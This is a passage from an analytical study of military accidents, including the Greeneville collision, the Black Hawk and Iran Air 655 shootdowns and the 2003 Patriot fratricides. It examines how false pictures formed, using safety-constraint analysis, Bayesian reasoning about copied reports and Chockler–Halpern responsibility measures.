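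The false course also came from a person, a technician whose guess went into the computer and appeared on the screens alongside measured bearings, where the captain could read it as machine data. The model allows for this with its loop from comprehension back to the display. But Shattuck and Miller say the ship's approach was absent from the display because the repeater was broken, and this explanation omits the working screens that showed the ship heading away. Repairing the repeater might have helped the captain recognise the new contact, but it would probably not have corrected the course, since the operators in the sonar room had full displays and also missed the approach.

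An investigator can cover such cases by breaking each stage into statements and noting the source and time of each. "Ship at bearing 007, from sonar" and "ship heading away, estimated by the technician at 12:58" would then be separate entries, and only one would be false.

Shattuck and Miller also claim, too strongly, that a decision maker's knowledge can be no better than what the sensors have detected. An officer with an airline timetable may correctly expect an airliner that the radar has not yet found. In Shattuck and Miller's own model, such knowledge can enter through colleagues and the lenses.

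### Accidents without a single first error

Even a detailed log may not show which error came first. The Greeneville's technician usually began by assuming that a new ship was 8,000 to 10,000 yards away. If he did so that day, his first estimate was wrong by about 30,000 yards, but it placed the ship too close, which was cautious and did no harm. The dangerous belief began with the change at 12:58. The captain's order to reach periscope depth in five minutes came more than half an hour later, so haste did not cause that belief, though it removed several chances to correct it.

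In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats an accident as a failure to enforce safety constraints, the limits that a system must stay within. For example, a submarine must not surface until the crew has established that the water above is clear. Leveson's method does not depend on finding a first error.

The analyst first identifies the constraints that should have prevented the accident, then maps who was supposed to enforce each one, from the operators up to headquarters. For every controller, human or automatic, they ask what instructions it could give, what feedback it received and what model of the situation it used. Control can fail when a controller omits a necessary action, takes an unsafe one, acts at the wrong time or stops too soon, or when two controllers each assume that the other is dealing with the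 problem. The analyst then looks at how this control structure changed over time.

Leveson applied the method to the shootdown of two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone destroyed the helicopters and killed all 26 people aboard. The fighter pilots' orders led them to expect no friendly aircraft in the zone before they arrived. The helicopters were transmitting an IFF code meant for use outside the zone, and the fighters' encrypted queries got no lasting friendly reply. The lead pilot flew past and mistook the Black Hawks, which were carrying external fuel tanks, for Iraqi Hind helicopters. His wingman radioed that he saw two helicopters, and the lead pilot took this as agreement that they were Hinds.

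A US radar aircraft was controlling the airspace. Some of its crew knew about the Black Hawks, and one controller had spoken to the helicopter crews earlier, but nobody warned the fighter pilots. The helicopter crews were on a different radio frequency and could not hear the fighter pilots discussing them.

An investigator could trace the lead pilot's belief well enough with Shattuck and Miller's stages. The sensors returned no reliable friendly reply, the pilot saw an unfamiliar outline, and he understood it as an enemy helicopter. The trace would then have to branch, because the wrong code, the misleading orders and the radar crew's silence had separate histories and were not earlier versions of the pilot's mistake. Leveson relates all three to one constraint, that fighters must know about friendly aircraft in their area, and asks why the Army, the Air Force and the radar crew were not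 enforcing it.

Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000), a study of the same shootdown, explains how such gaps develop. Planners write rules for a dangerous and tightly coordinated operation. During long quiet periods, each group replaces the rules that get in the way of its own work with more convenient habits. Snook calls this slow departure from the written rules "practical drift". The new habits work as long as the groups rarely depend on one another. When the groups suddenly have to coordinate, each expects the others to be following the original rules. In northern Iraq, Army helicopter crews had become used to entering the zone before the fighters, while the fighter pilots still expected to be first.

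The Greeneville's crew had drifted in a similar way. The technician was supposed to keep a paper plot of every contact's bearing, which the other officers could have used to follow the ship's movement. He stopped at about 13:00, partly because guests were standing in the way, and told NTSB investigators that he had never kept the plot on a visitor cruise. At nine of the 13 watch stations on that shift, the person on duty was not the one assigned. The submarine still looked excellent from outside, since it was clean and its crew was happy. It was outside the normal deployment cycle, and its squadron had not given it a formal tactical examination since 1998.

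Most of the constraints that could have prevented the collision were formally in place, but enforcing them depended heavily on the captain, who was setting them aside. A more senior officer, aboard as an escort, thought the captain was moving too fast but decided to wait until they were back in port to discuss it. The second-in-command considered the five-minute order aggressive and also said nothing. Tracing the technician's false estimate would not reveal this weakness, because neither man had contributed to the estimate.

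A disadvantage of Leveson's approach is that almost any large organisation has missing or poorly enforced constraints, so an analyst can keep finding more at higher levels without showing which of them made a difference. Tracing information through dated stages produces claims that can be disproved from a log, as the claim about the effect of the 9,000-yard entry was in the Greeneville case. The two methods work better together, because a trace can establish when the correct information was available and who lacked it, and an analysis of constraints can then explain why nobody was responsible for passing it on.

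### The effect of knowing the outcome

Both methods usually start from an accident, so the analyst already knows which facts turned out to matter. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, describe two ways this distorts judgement. One is outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision more harshly when it ended badly. In one experiment, anaesthesiologists rated the same care as substandard when the patient was harmed and as acceptable when the patient was not.

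Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was. In the usual experiment, one group reads about an event and estimates how likely various outcomes were. Another group reads the same account, learns what happened, and makes the same estimates while trying to ignore that knowledge. The informed group rates the known outcome as more likely, even when warned about the bias. People also overestimate what others knew beforehand and misremember what they knew themselves.

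The 4,000-yard estimate on the Greeneville was one of several at the time, though in hindsight it looks like the most important number in the control room. The technician was more worried about a ship that sonar had only just found. He told investigators that his distance estimates were wrong more than half the time. He was mistaken to trust the periscope over the computer, but the decision was not absurd given that experience.

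According to Woods and Cook, the search for causes tends to stop at the person nearest the failure who could have acted differently. In the official accounts of the Greeneville collision, the search stopped at different points. A Navy memorandum in the Star-Bulletin (2001) agreed with the court that the captain's disregard of his standing orders was a cause. NTSB's *Collision between the U.S. Navy Submarine USS Greeneville and Japanese Motor Vessel* gives the probable cause as poor communication among four members of the team, together with the captain's order to surface. These findings are compatible, but the first points towards replacing or disciplining a captain and the second towards changing how a team works.

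Reviewers can fault some decisions without relying on hindsight, because the order to report ships within 4,000 yards and the rule about steady courses both existed before the collision. But breaches may also be common on cruises that end safely, and if so, they explain less than they seem to. Woods and Cook point out that a reviewer with a standard can find "errors" in almost any episode. A fairer test would compare the Greeneville's last hour before the collision with other visitor cruises, or give reviewers the log up to 13:39 without telling them the outcome.

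### What three reports are worth

It is easy to say in hindsight that a crew should have doubted its reports. A simple calculation shows how much it matters whether those reports were independent.

Suppose that the destroyer in the invented strait detects a new contact. From the local traffic, the odds that it is hostile are 1 to 20, or just under 5 per cent. An operator reports it as hostile, and such a report is five times as likely for a hostile contact as for a harmless one. By Bayes's rule, the report multiplies the odds by 5. Two more operators then say the same. If all three judged independently, the odds become

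1/20 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 125/20 = 6.25 to 1,

which is a probability of about 86 per cent. If the other two merely repeated the first, there is only one piece of evidence:

1/20 × 5 = 1 to 4, or 20 per cent.

The captain hears the same three sentences whether the reports are independent or share a source. Under the threshold from the earlier discussion of rules of engagement, a captain who considers a wrongful shot as bad as a missed attacker should fire when the probability that the target is an attacker is above 50 per cent. The three reports would justify firing only if they were independent.

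Even a small chance of copying makes agreement between operators much weaker evidence. If an operator working alone reports "hostile" for half of all hostile contacts and a tenth of harmless ones, each independent report carries the same factor of 5. With a one-in-ten chance that the other two operators are copying, three matching reports multiply the odds by about 15 instead of 125, and the probability that the contact is hostile falls from 86 to 43 per cent. Three independent operators would all mistake a harmless contact for a hostile one only once in a thousand cases, so most false agreement comes from copying.

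Operators at separate consoles are also not fully independent if they study the same misleading radar echo, because they may make the same mistake without speaking to each other. On the Greeneville, the officer of the deck, the captain and the technician all failed to see a ship, but they were looking through the same periscope, the technician on a video monitor, and haze and swell affected all of them. The electronic watch, which listened for nearby radars, was a separate source, though it also had little more than a minute. The technician had good reason to give these reports some weight, but less than the same number of independent reports would deserve.

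### Degrees of responsibility

Once the crew has fired, an investigator may want to know how much each report contributed. The obvious test is whether the outcome would have been different without that report. This test fails when several reports would each have been enough. Removing any one of them changes nothing, so none appears to have caused the firing.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with this by asking how many other things would have to change before the factor became decisive. If that number is k, the factor's degree of responsibility is

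1/(k + 1).

A factor that did not cause the outcome scores 0. In an election won 6–5, each of the winner's voters was decisive, so k is 0 and each scores 1. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote mattered, so k is 5 and each scores 1/6.

Suppose four operators on the invented destroyer report "hostile", and the captain would have fired on hearing any one of them. If the four judged independently, the other three reports would have to disappear before the remaining one became decisive, so each report scores 1/4. If three operators copied the first, changing the first report would change them all, and the captain would not fire. Nothing else would have to change, so the first report scores 1.

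The copies score 1/2 each because one change is enough to make any of them decisive. The investigator imagines that the first operator stayed silent, which also silences the other two copies, while the chosen operator still said "hostile". Since the score measures how close a report came to being decisive, rather than fault, a copied report scores higher than an independent one because silencing one source removes all the other reports.

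The scores also depend on the captain's rule for combining the reports. If the captain had needed all four reports before firing, each independent report would score 1. An investigator therefore needs to know both that rule and who copied whom, and can't learn either from a log of identical labels.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person could have expected given what they knew, or perhaps should have known. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has responsibility 1 and the rest have 0, but each has blame of 1/10. Similarly, the first operator on the destroyer might have thought the others were equally likely to copy the report or to reach the same view independently. The operator's blame would then be halfway between 1 and 1/4, or 5/8.

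*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that considers what is normal, because normality is known to affect what people call a cause. Practical drift makes this refinement difficult to apply. Abandoning the contact plot was abnormal under the Greeneville's written orders, but the technician said he always did it on visitor cruises.

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the other actions a person could have taken, both of which matter to moral responsibility. Their score can therefore be high for someone who did nothing wrong. The Ehime Maru's departure from Honolulu at noon scores 1 because the collision would not have happened without it, although only the submarine had a duty to avoid a collision.

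## The recorded case of USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes fired two missiles at an aircraft they believed was an Iranian F-14 fighter. It was an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and all 290 people aboard died. The Vincennes carried Aegis, the Navy's most advanced system for tracking aircraft and directing missiles. Its computers correctly recorded the airliner's height, speed and transponder code from take-off to impact, but several of the reports that reached the captain were wrong.

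Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation. His report appears in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), with comments by General George Crist, the regional commander, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The public version has many deletions. Analysts could use the ship's tapes to reconstruct which buttons most operators pressed and what their consoles displayed, but they could not do this for the captain and two of his senior officers. Nobody had recorded the crew's internal voice circuits, so the evidence of what people said to one another comes from memory.

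Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980, and both were attacking merchant ships in the Persian Gulf. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the US frigate Stark, which was not ready to defend itself, and American commanders then received clearer authority to fire before an attacker did. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by military and civil aircraft, and intelligence reports warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. When the airliner took off, the Vincennes had been fighting Iranian small boats for about four minutes. One of its guns then jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to aim the other threw books and equipment around the combat information centre.

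### Seven minutes in the recordings and in memory

Times here are Iranian, and distances are in nautical miles from the Vincennes.

| Time | Ship's recordings | Crew's actions and later recollections |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | Detected at 47 miles, civil code 6760 | Several recall hearing that an F-14 or F-4 had taken off |
| 10:18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet, 232 knots | An operator checks the airline schedule |
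| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, 334 knots, no military code | The same operator reports a military code and a "possible F-14" |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet, 350 knots | One officer suggests a commercial aircraft; another operator recalls 8,000 feet and descending |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet, 360 knots | Recalled heights range from 9,000 to 12,000 feet; the captain holds fire |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, 371 knots | One operator recalls 11,000 feet, two recall under 8,000 |
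| 10:24 | Launch at 10 miles and 12,950 feet; impact at 8 miles and 13,500 feet | Recalled heights range from 6,000 to 10,000 feet |

Captain Will Rogers was directing the fight against the boats and relied on spoken reports about the aircraft. At 10:21 his air warfare adviser told the task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, that an F-14 was approaching and that the ship intended to fire at 20 miles. Less agreed, provided the ship warned the aircraft first. Less had no live data from the cruiser and could not check the identification, so his agreement added no evidence for it. Rogers held fire when the aircraft came within 20 miles because his ship had detected no radar signals from it. He gave the order to fire at about 10:24:05.

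The official figures conflict on small points. Fogarty counts 7 minutes 8 seconds from detection to impact. Crist counts 7 minutes 5 seconds from detection to the decision to fire. Together, these figures would leave three seconds for the missiles to launch and arrive, but the airliner flew about two miles in the nearly 20 seconds between launch and impact.

### A military reply from the wrong place

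The main evidence for an F-14 was a single IFF reply. At about 10:20 the identification supervisor reported Mode 2, code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The ship's central computer, which matches replies to tracks, held only Mode 3, code 6760, the airliner's civil code. The supervisor had read the military code on a separate unit, whose replies were not always matched to a track.

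The operator had selected the airliner on his console as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The marker on his screen moved with the aircraft, but the window in which the unit accepted replies stayed over the airfield until someone moved it by hand. At 300 knots, the airliner would have flown seven and a half miles in that time. A military aircraft on the ground could have answered the unit's query instead, and its reply could have reached the ship because layers of air near the sea were trapping radio waves that day and carrying them farther than usual.

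If this explanation is right, the error began with the supervisor's misunderstanding of the system. He apparently did not realise where his unit was listening, and he attributed a genuine reply to the wrong aircraft. Crist called the explanation plausible but said nobody could verify the signal's source. Fogarty also mentions a second Iranian aircraft sending Mode 1, code 11, which an operator might confuse with Mode 2, code 1100. The ship's radar did not report that aircraft until 10:24, so it could explain the 10:20 report only if its transponder had been replying from the ground.

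The tactical information coordinator, a relatively junior operator who helped maintain the air picture, queried the aircraft again and received only a civil code (Mode 3). Iranian military aircraft had also used civil codes and sometimes followed airline routes, so the crew treated a Mode 3 reply as almost no evidence against an F-14, but a Mode 2 reply as strong evidence for one.

The crew may also have suspected an F-14 before the reply. Three people recalled hearing at 10:17 that an Iranian fighter had taken off, though they said so days later, when they knew what had happened next. The crew had reason to expect a fighter, because in the previous month American ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and two were airliners. Airliners were far more common in the sky, with at least 1,775 commercial flights passing through Oman's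 control centre in one week that July, but ships rarely had reason to challenge them. A crew's experience of suspicious contacts therefore consisted mostly of Iranian military aircraft.

### Signs of an ordinary flight

Flight 655 took off late, at 10:17, but Fogarty's findings give its scheduled departure as 09:50 in one place and 09:59 in another. Crowe uses the longer delay of 27 minutes, as does Cox (2018) in *The Fog of War*, an account by the director of the Navy's history office. Rochlin (1990), in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*, uses the shorter delay of 18 minutes and argues that the passengers would probably have survived without it, because it brought the airliner onto the radar just after the shooting had started.

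The flight's lateness alone does not explain why the crew missed it in the schedule. Fogarty lists ten departures from Bandar Abbas that day. Flight 655 was the only one before 12:40, so a short list for that airport would have made it obvious, but the crew had no such list to hand. Shuger, a naval officer who had served in the Gulf, writes in *Why did the Navy shoot down 290 civilians?* that nobody had written the flights on a status board or loaded them into the computers, and a crew member had to leaf through hundreds of pages.

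Cox adds that the room was dark and that Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones. Even in later accounts, the stated times vary with the clock used. Cox puts the take-off at 09:47, which was 10:17 in Iran and 10:47 in Dubai. The failed search should have counted for little, since a hurried reader could easily miss an entry, but the crew had no other quick way to find out whether an airliner was due.

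The airliner's position also looked suspicious. Its airway was 20 miles wide, and at impact the aircraft was 3.35 miles from the middle, well inside the airway. But whoever drew the airway on the large screen in front of Rogers's air warfare adviser had shown it as a single line, slightly to one side of the true centre, so viewers could not see that the aircraft was within its limits. Rogers believed that airliners kept to the centreline, so the deviation made him more suspicious of this one.

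The pilot's silence was a weaker sign of hostility than it seemed. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy climbing and dealing with air traffic control to monitor the civil distress frequency. The warnings did not clearly say which aircraft they were for, and one on the military distress frequency addressed an "Iranian F-14". Fogarty's summary lists five warnings on the military frequency and four on the civil one. Cox counts seven on the military frequency and three on the civil one, and notes that the ship sent none on the frequencies the pilot was using to talk to controllers.

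### Track number 4474

Rogers later offered an explanation of how his crew could have reported a descent without misreading their screens. The fullest version is in Dotterway's 1992 Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, which draws on interviews with Rogers.

In this account, the Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474. The frigate Sides had also detected the aircraft and reported it over the data link as 4131, a number outside the block assigned to that ship. Aegis matched both numbers to one aircraft, then automatically kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse without alerting the operators. Meanwhile, the destroyer Spruance had given the number 4474 to an A-6, a US attack jet over the Gulf of Oman, and the British ship HMS Manchester brought that track into the Vincennes's data link.

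When the airliner was about 20 miles away, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed in the number and reported an aircraft descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots. The report accurately described a different aircraft, a jet more than 100 miles away.

Cox tells this story as fact, but *The Vicennes incident*, a later article on the same theory, calls it only one possible explanation. The Department of Defense report confirms part of it. Its timeline lists the airliner first as track 4474 and later as 4131. At 10:22, the operator of one weapons console selected another aircraft's track, also numbered 4474, for five seconds. That aircraft was 110 miles away at 11,900 feet, flying at 448 knots, and its track disappeared from the system 40 seconds later. The published report does not identify the aircraft, say that it was descending, or mention Rogers's question. It does say that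 no two aircraft shared the number 4131, and concludes that there was no problem of crossed tracks. That conclusion does not address Rogers's claim, which is about the reuse of 4474.

Dotterway's best evidence is that two operators remembered the airliner flying at 445 and 450 knots, close to the distant jet's 448, although the airliner never exceeded 385. The rest of the argument is weaker. Dotterway divided 18 altitudes the crew recalled into those close to the recordings and those far off, and found that one group showed a climb and the other a descent. The thesis treats this as a sign that the crew's figures came from two aircraft, but the same pattern would appear if the crew had followed one aircraft accurately at first and inaccurately later.

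The timing also suggests that the exchange does not fully explain the false reports of descent. In the published timeline, only one console selected the distant jet, for five seconds. By Crowe's reckoning, the captain began receiving the false reports just after 10:23:45, when the second track 4474 had already left the system. Some operators remembered an earlier descent, so the jet could have prompted the idea that the aircraft was descending, but it could not have supplied the later figures.

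No recording of Rogers's question exists, so this part of the account depends on his word, and his memory of other events is disputed. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, David Carlson, who commanded the Sides, dates a tense encounter with an Iranian warship to 2 June, while Rogers's memoir dates it to 14 June and portrays him as cautious. Carlson, a critic of Rogers, is not a neutral witness either. Even if Rogers's account is wrong, the number exchange was a design fault, because Aegis could change an aircraft's track number without alerting the people using it.

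### Reports of a descent

The false reports to the captain came mainly from the tactical information coordinator. He was afraid the gun battle would make the senior officers forget the aircraft, so he called out updates whenever the crowded voice circuit was free. Towards the end he was shouting. Rogers's air warfare adviser accepted the reports and passed them on, although a glance at the console in front of him would have shown the aircraft climbing. The adviser later said he had worked with these operators, considered them reliable and had no reason to doubt them.

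Fogarty suggests that the coordinator may have called out distances that others heard as heights, or that he confused the two on his screen. The reported heights fit these explanations well. Crist says that the reports described a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, which is the rate that results from reading distance in miles as height in thousands of feet. The coordinator remembered the airliner staying at 11,000 feet from 15 miles to 11 miles, then being at 10,000 feet at 10 miles. From 11 miles inwards, his heights in thousands of feet therefore matched the distances in miles. His height at 15 miles was correct, but at 10 miles the airliner was actually at 12,950 feet.

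According to Crowe, three other people supported the coordinator's belief, but it is not clear that they reached it independently. If they were repeating him, their agreement added little evidence, as the earlier calculation for copied reports shows. Their memories may also have come to agree after the event. The air control supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which Fogarty matched to a reading taken 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when the aircraft was falling into the sea. Others also remembered 7,800 feet, and some of them placed it before the launch.

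A written report from the Vincennes that evening gave the same height, a descent, a speed of 445 knots and a wrong civil code, 6675. The identification supervisor and an air controller later recalled the same wrong code. Investigators began their interviews on 6 July. By then the witnesses had had three days to discuss the event, and some may have seen the report.

Radio warnings from the time are better evidence than these memories. They gave the airliner's height as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, consistent with the computer data. The operator who spoke on the military frequency later remembered that the aircraft had reached 12,000 feet and begun to descend before it came within 20 miles, but his own warnings had described a climb.

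The sources disagree about how long the captain heard reports that the aircraft was descending. Crowe puts the first report 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, while Crist places the reports in the final minute and 40 seconds. The false account soon reached Washington. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's first public statements with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour, at an altitude between 7,000 and 9,000 feet. The ship's figure for the aircraft's speed, 445 knots, equals 512 miles an hour.

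### The same aircraft seen from USS Sides

The Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and had less advanced equipment, yet its crew judged the aircraft correctly. Carlson aimed a missile radar at it, which might have made a military pilot react, but the aircraft did not respond. Stars and Stripes (1989) reports that his reasons for deciding it was no threat included its height and distance, how far from the Sides it would pass, the absence of radar signals, and the limited known ability of F-14s to attack ships.

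This last reason suggests that Carlson thought the aircraft harmless even if it was an F-14. Cox goes further, saying Carlson recognised it as an airliner. Some of his crew certainly did. Two of them remembered identifying it as a "Haj" flight, the crews' nickname for this service, and telling the officer in charge of the ship's tactics, who did not remember being told.

Carlson's judgement did not reach the Vincennes. In an article quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*, he says that he "wondered aloud in disbelief" when the cruiser announced its plan to fire, but did not think to push for another check of the IFF. According to Cox, he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture than his own. The cruiser's reputation thus discouraged him from correcting it, though he was the one commander well placed to do so.

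At 10:23 the Sides broadcast a warning to an aircraft, identifying it by its position and its civil code, 6760. The radio operator on the Vincennes remembered another ship's warning at that point because he had been about to send one himself. There is no sign that anyone compared the code in the warning with the identification of the aircraft as an F-14.

Rochlin overstates the comparison when he writes that the low-technology ship succeeded and the high-technology ship failed "in precisely the same circumstances". The Sides was not fighting small boats, and the airliner was going to pass it but was flying almost straight at the Vincennes. The comparison proves that the available data allowed a correct judgement, but it can't separate the effect of Aegis from the effects of danger and workload.

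### Three explanations for the false picture

Fogarty concluded that stress and a fixed expectation had probably distorted what the crew perceived. After the military IFF reply, he wrote, the coordinator seemed to have unconsciously fitted the data to a scenario he already believed. Fogarty called this "scenario fulfillment". He also thought the coordinator had informally taken the lead because he saw the officer in charge of air defence as weak and inexperienced, and that everyone then accepted the coordinator's reports.

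In *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (1992), Nancy Roberts, who supervised Dotterway's thesis, doubts that investigators had enough evidence for this. She quotes a Navy medical team's report, taken from Rogers's memoir, which found it "highly implausible" that five or more experienced operators would all misperceive their screens in the same way. Roberts treats this as the team that had advised Fogarty, although Fogarty signed his report on 28 July, before the team left the ship on 7 August. The medical team's finding is compatible with the investigators' if only one man misread his screen and others repeated what he said.

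Roberts also describes how the stress explanation gained authority as others repeated it. Fogarty wrote that stress "may have played a major role". Five psychologists then read his report and told Congress that predictable failures of judgement under stress had clearly contributed, and Congress funded a research programme on decisions under stress. The psychologists' testimony was a common-source report, since it relied on the findings it seemed to confirm.

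Crowe emphasised that Aegis had worked as designed. Its sensors had collected accurate data, and nobody had ever claimed that it could identify a type of aircraft. He blamed the battle, the lack of time, and Iran, which had let an airliner fly into the fighting. But he judged the equipment only by what the computers measured, not by whether the captain could see the aircraft's altitude or an operator could tell where his query window was. His proposals for better displays suggest that he saw a problem with how the system presented information.

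Rochlin objected to the question the inquiry asked. By naval tradition a captain answers for everything that happens to his ship, so the investigators asked whether Rogers had acted reasonably on the information he had. Rochlin thought they should have asked why that information was so wrong and how the situation had become so dangerous. He argued that stress could not be the answer, because a warship that works only when its crew is calm has failed as a weapon. He also thought that a system built to control a battle from one central picture gave its crew less practice in considering other explanations, and that the shootdown might never have happened without Aegis.

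The criticism is partly unfair to Fogarty, who did examine how the crew was organised. Rogers had moved his best air defence officer to a seat beside him as adviser and left a less experienced officer in the old post. The adviser also had to report to higher command by radio, which left him less time to check the air picture. Crist concluded that the change had removed a second check on the operators' reports. But Fogarty did not ask why one ship had an inexperienced officer, a crowded voice circuit and a screen that did not show altitude, all at the same time.

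Cox writes that the public report also did not mention that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters in pursuit of the boats, after one of them had fired a short burst at the ship's helicopter, probably as a warning. Crowe had told the press that the ship was in international waters, and later admitted that this was wrong. An inquiry limited to the seven minutes would miss the earlier choices that put the cruiser under the airway.

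Rochlin's claim about Aegis is harder to support. He had watched combat centres on aircraft carriers during exercises, but his evidence about this fight came from the report he criticised. Comparing two ships in different positions also can't establish the effect of a design.

### Would accurate reports have changed the decision?

Crowe argued that the errors probably made no difference. Without the F-14 label, he wrote, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. An attacker could use a civil code, fly in an airway, or strike from 13,000 feet. Knowing the correct height would therefore probably not have been enough to tell whether the aircraft was hostile.

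Fogarty lists 16 grounds for Rogers's decision to fire, and most would have held even if the crew had reported everything accurately. For example, the aircraft had come from an airfield that fighters used, it was flying towards the ship, it did not answer warnings, and a battle was under way. Five of the grounds depended at least partly on errors: the reported military code, the reported descent, a supposed turn towards the frigate Elmer Montgomery, an apparent attack manoeuvre, and the weapons an F-14 could carry.

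Crowe removes the errors one at a time. As Chockler and Halpern explain in their work on responsibility, this test can miss a cause when another would have produced the same result. The F-14 label suggests a fighter and the report of a descent suggests an attack, so either one still suggests a threat when the other is removed. The relevant comparison is with a captain who hears that the aircraft is climbing steadily inside an airway, sends only a civil code, and may be a scheduled flight. Fogarty considered something close to this and wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the data from his own system, he "might not have engaged". Crist thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal".

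Rogers's behaviour also suggests that evidence could change his mind. He had announced he would fire at 20 miles but waited until the aircraft was about 10 miles away, because the expected radar signals were missing. A captain determined to shoot at any unidentified aircraft would have had no reason to wait. Carlson's judgement supports this too, since he had heard the F-14 identification and still considered the aircraft harmless to his own ship.

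Errors on the Vincennes also affected Less, who was not aboard and approved the engagement after hearing that the aircraft was an F-14. He might have hesitated if the crew had reported an unidentified aircraft climbing on an airline route, and a question from him might have prompted the check that Rogers's adviser never made. In his argument, Crowe considers only what Rogers would have done, not how Less might have responded.

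Crowe shows only that no single correction was certain to prevent the launch. The evidence suggests a fair chance that correcting the whole picture would have prevented it. That remains uncertain, because the airliner would still have been flying directly toward the ship without answering radio warnings, and Rogers had less than four minutes from first learning of the threat.

### Proposed changes to the displays

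In the most direct proposal, Fogarty asked the Navy to find a way to make the IFF unit's query window follow the aircraft that the operator had selected. This would remove the probable entry point of the military code without requiring operators to remember anything extra in a crisis.

Crowe also asked the Navy to consider showing aircraft altitudes on the large screens that Rogers and his senior officers used, and he wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. The screens gave a track's position and identity, but its current altitude appeared only on the smaller console readouts. After visiting a replica of the combat centre, Crowe recommended separating crucial data from the rest and putting it on the large screens, so that officers would not have to keep looking from one display to another. With such a screen, Rogers could have noticed that the spoken reports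 did not match the computer's data, even while he was following the boats.

Some proposals concerned crew duties, training and radio warnings rather than the displays themselves. Fogarty recommended that the air warfare adviser stop acting as a radio operator, and that the Navy practise telling airliners from attackers, for example with target drones that flew like commercial aircraft. He also wanted radio warnings to include the aircraft's civil code, as the warning from the Sides had. Crist rejected Fogarty's wording because he considered the warning adequate as already revised after the shootdown.

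The published recommendations did not include an alert for when Aegis changed a track's number, so an officer with a better screen could still have asked about track 4474 and received accurate information about another aircraft.

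## Shootdowns that began with a false machine picture: Patriot in 2003 and Flight 752 in 2020

On the Vincennes, the computers had the airliner's correct height, speed and code, and most of the errors came from people. In three later shootdowns, the screen was already wrong when the crew looked at it. US Army Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq after their equipment showed incoming missiles. In January 2020, an Iranian missile unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people aboard, after its display showed the airliner in the wrong part of the sky.

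### How Patriot labels an aircraft as a missile

A Patriot battery has launchers, a radar and a control station in a van. The computer calculates each object's height, speed and path, uses them to classify the object, and displays the matching symbol. In semi-automatic mode the battery fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely, and the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage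 each step of an engagement.

According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot's job in Iraq in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles. Batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal, but by then Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft. A friendly jet was therefore in danger mainly if the system misclassified it as a missile.

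### The Tornado

Early on 23 March, local time, a Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing both crew members.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. Patriot's computer identified anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile in service worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

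The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried the track, got no reply, and fired under their self-defence rules. The missing reply had helped to produce the symbol, though the two looked like separate reasons to fire. The board found that an encrypted Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification. The missing reply was therefore a common-source report and added little to the symbol.

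Both ends of the IFF exchange had problems. Ground crew had successfully tested the Tornado's Mode 4 before engine start, and the navigator later checked the switches, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a type of power failure that might not trigger a cockpit warning. The RAF had a procedure for aircraft returning without IFF, but the crew could use it only if they knew their IFF had failed.

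The battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft were using. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. Loading them would have helped only if the Tornado could still answer in Mode 1, which a power failure may also have prevented.

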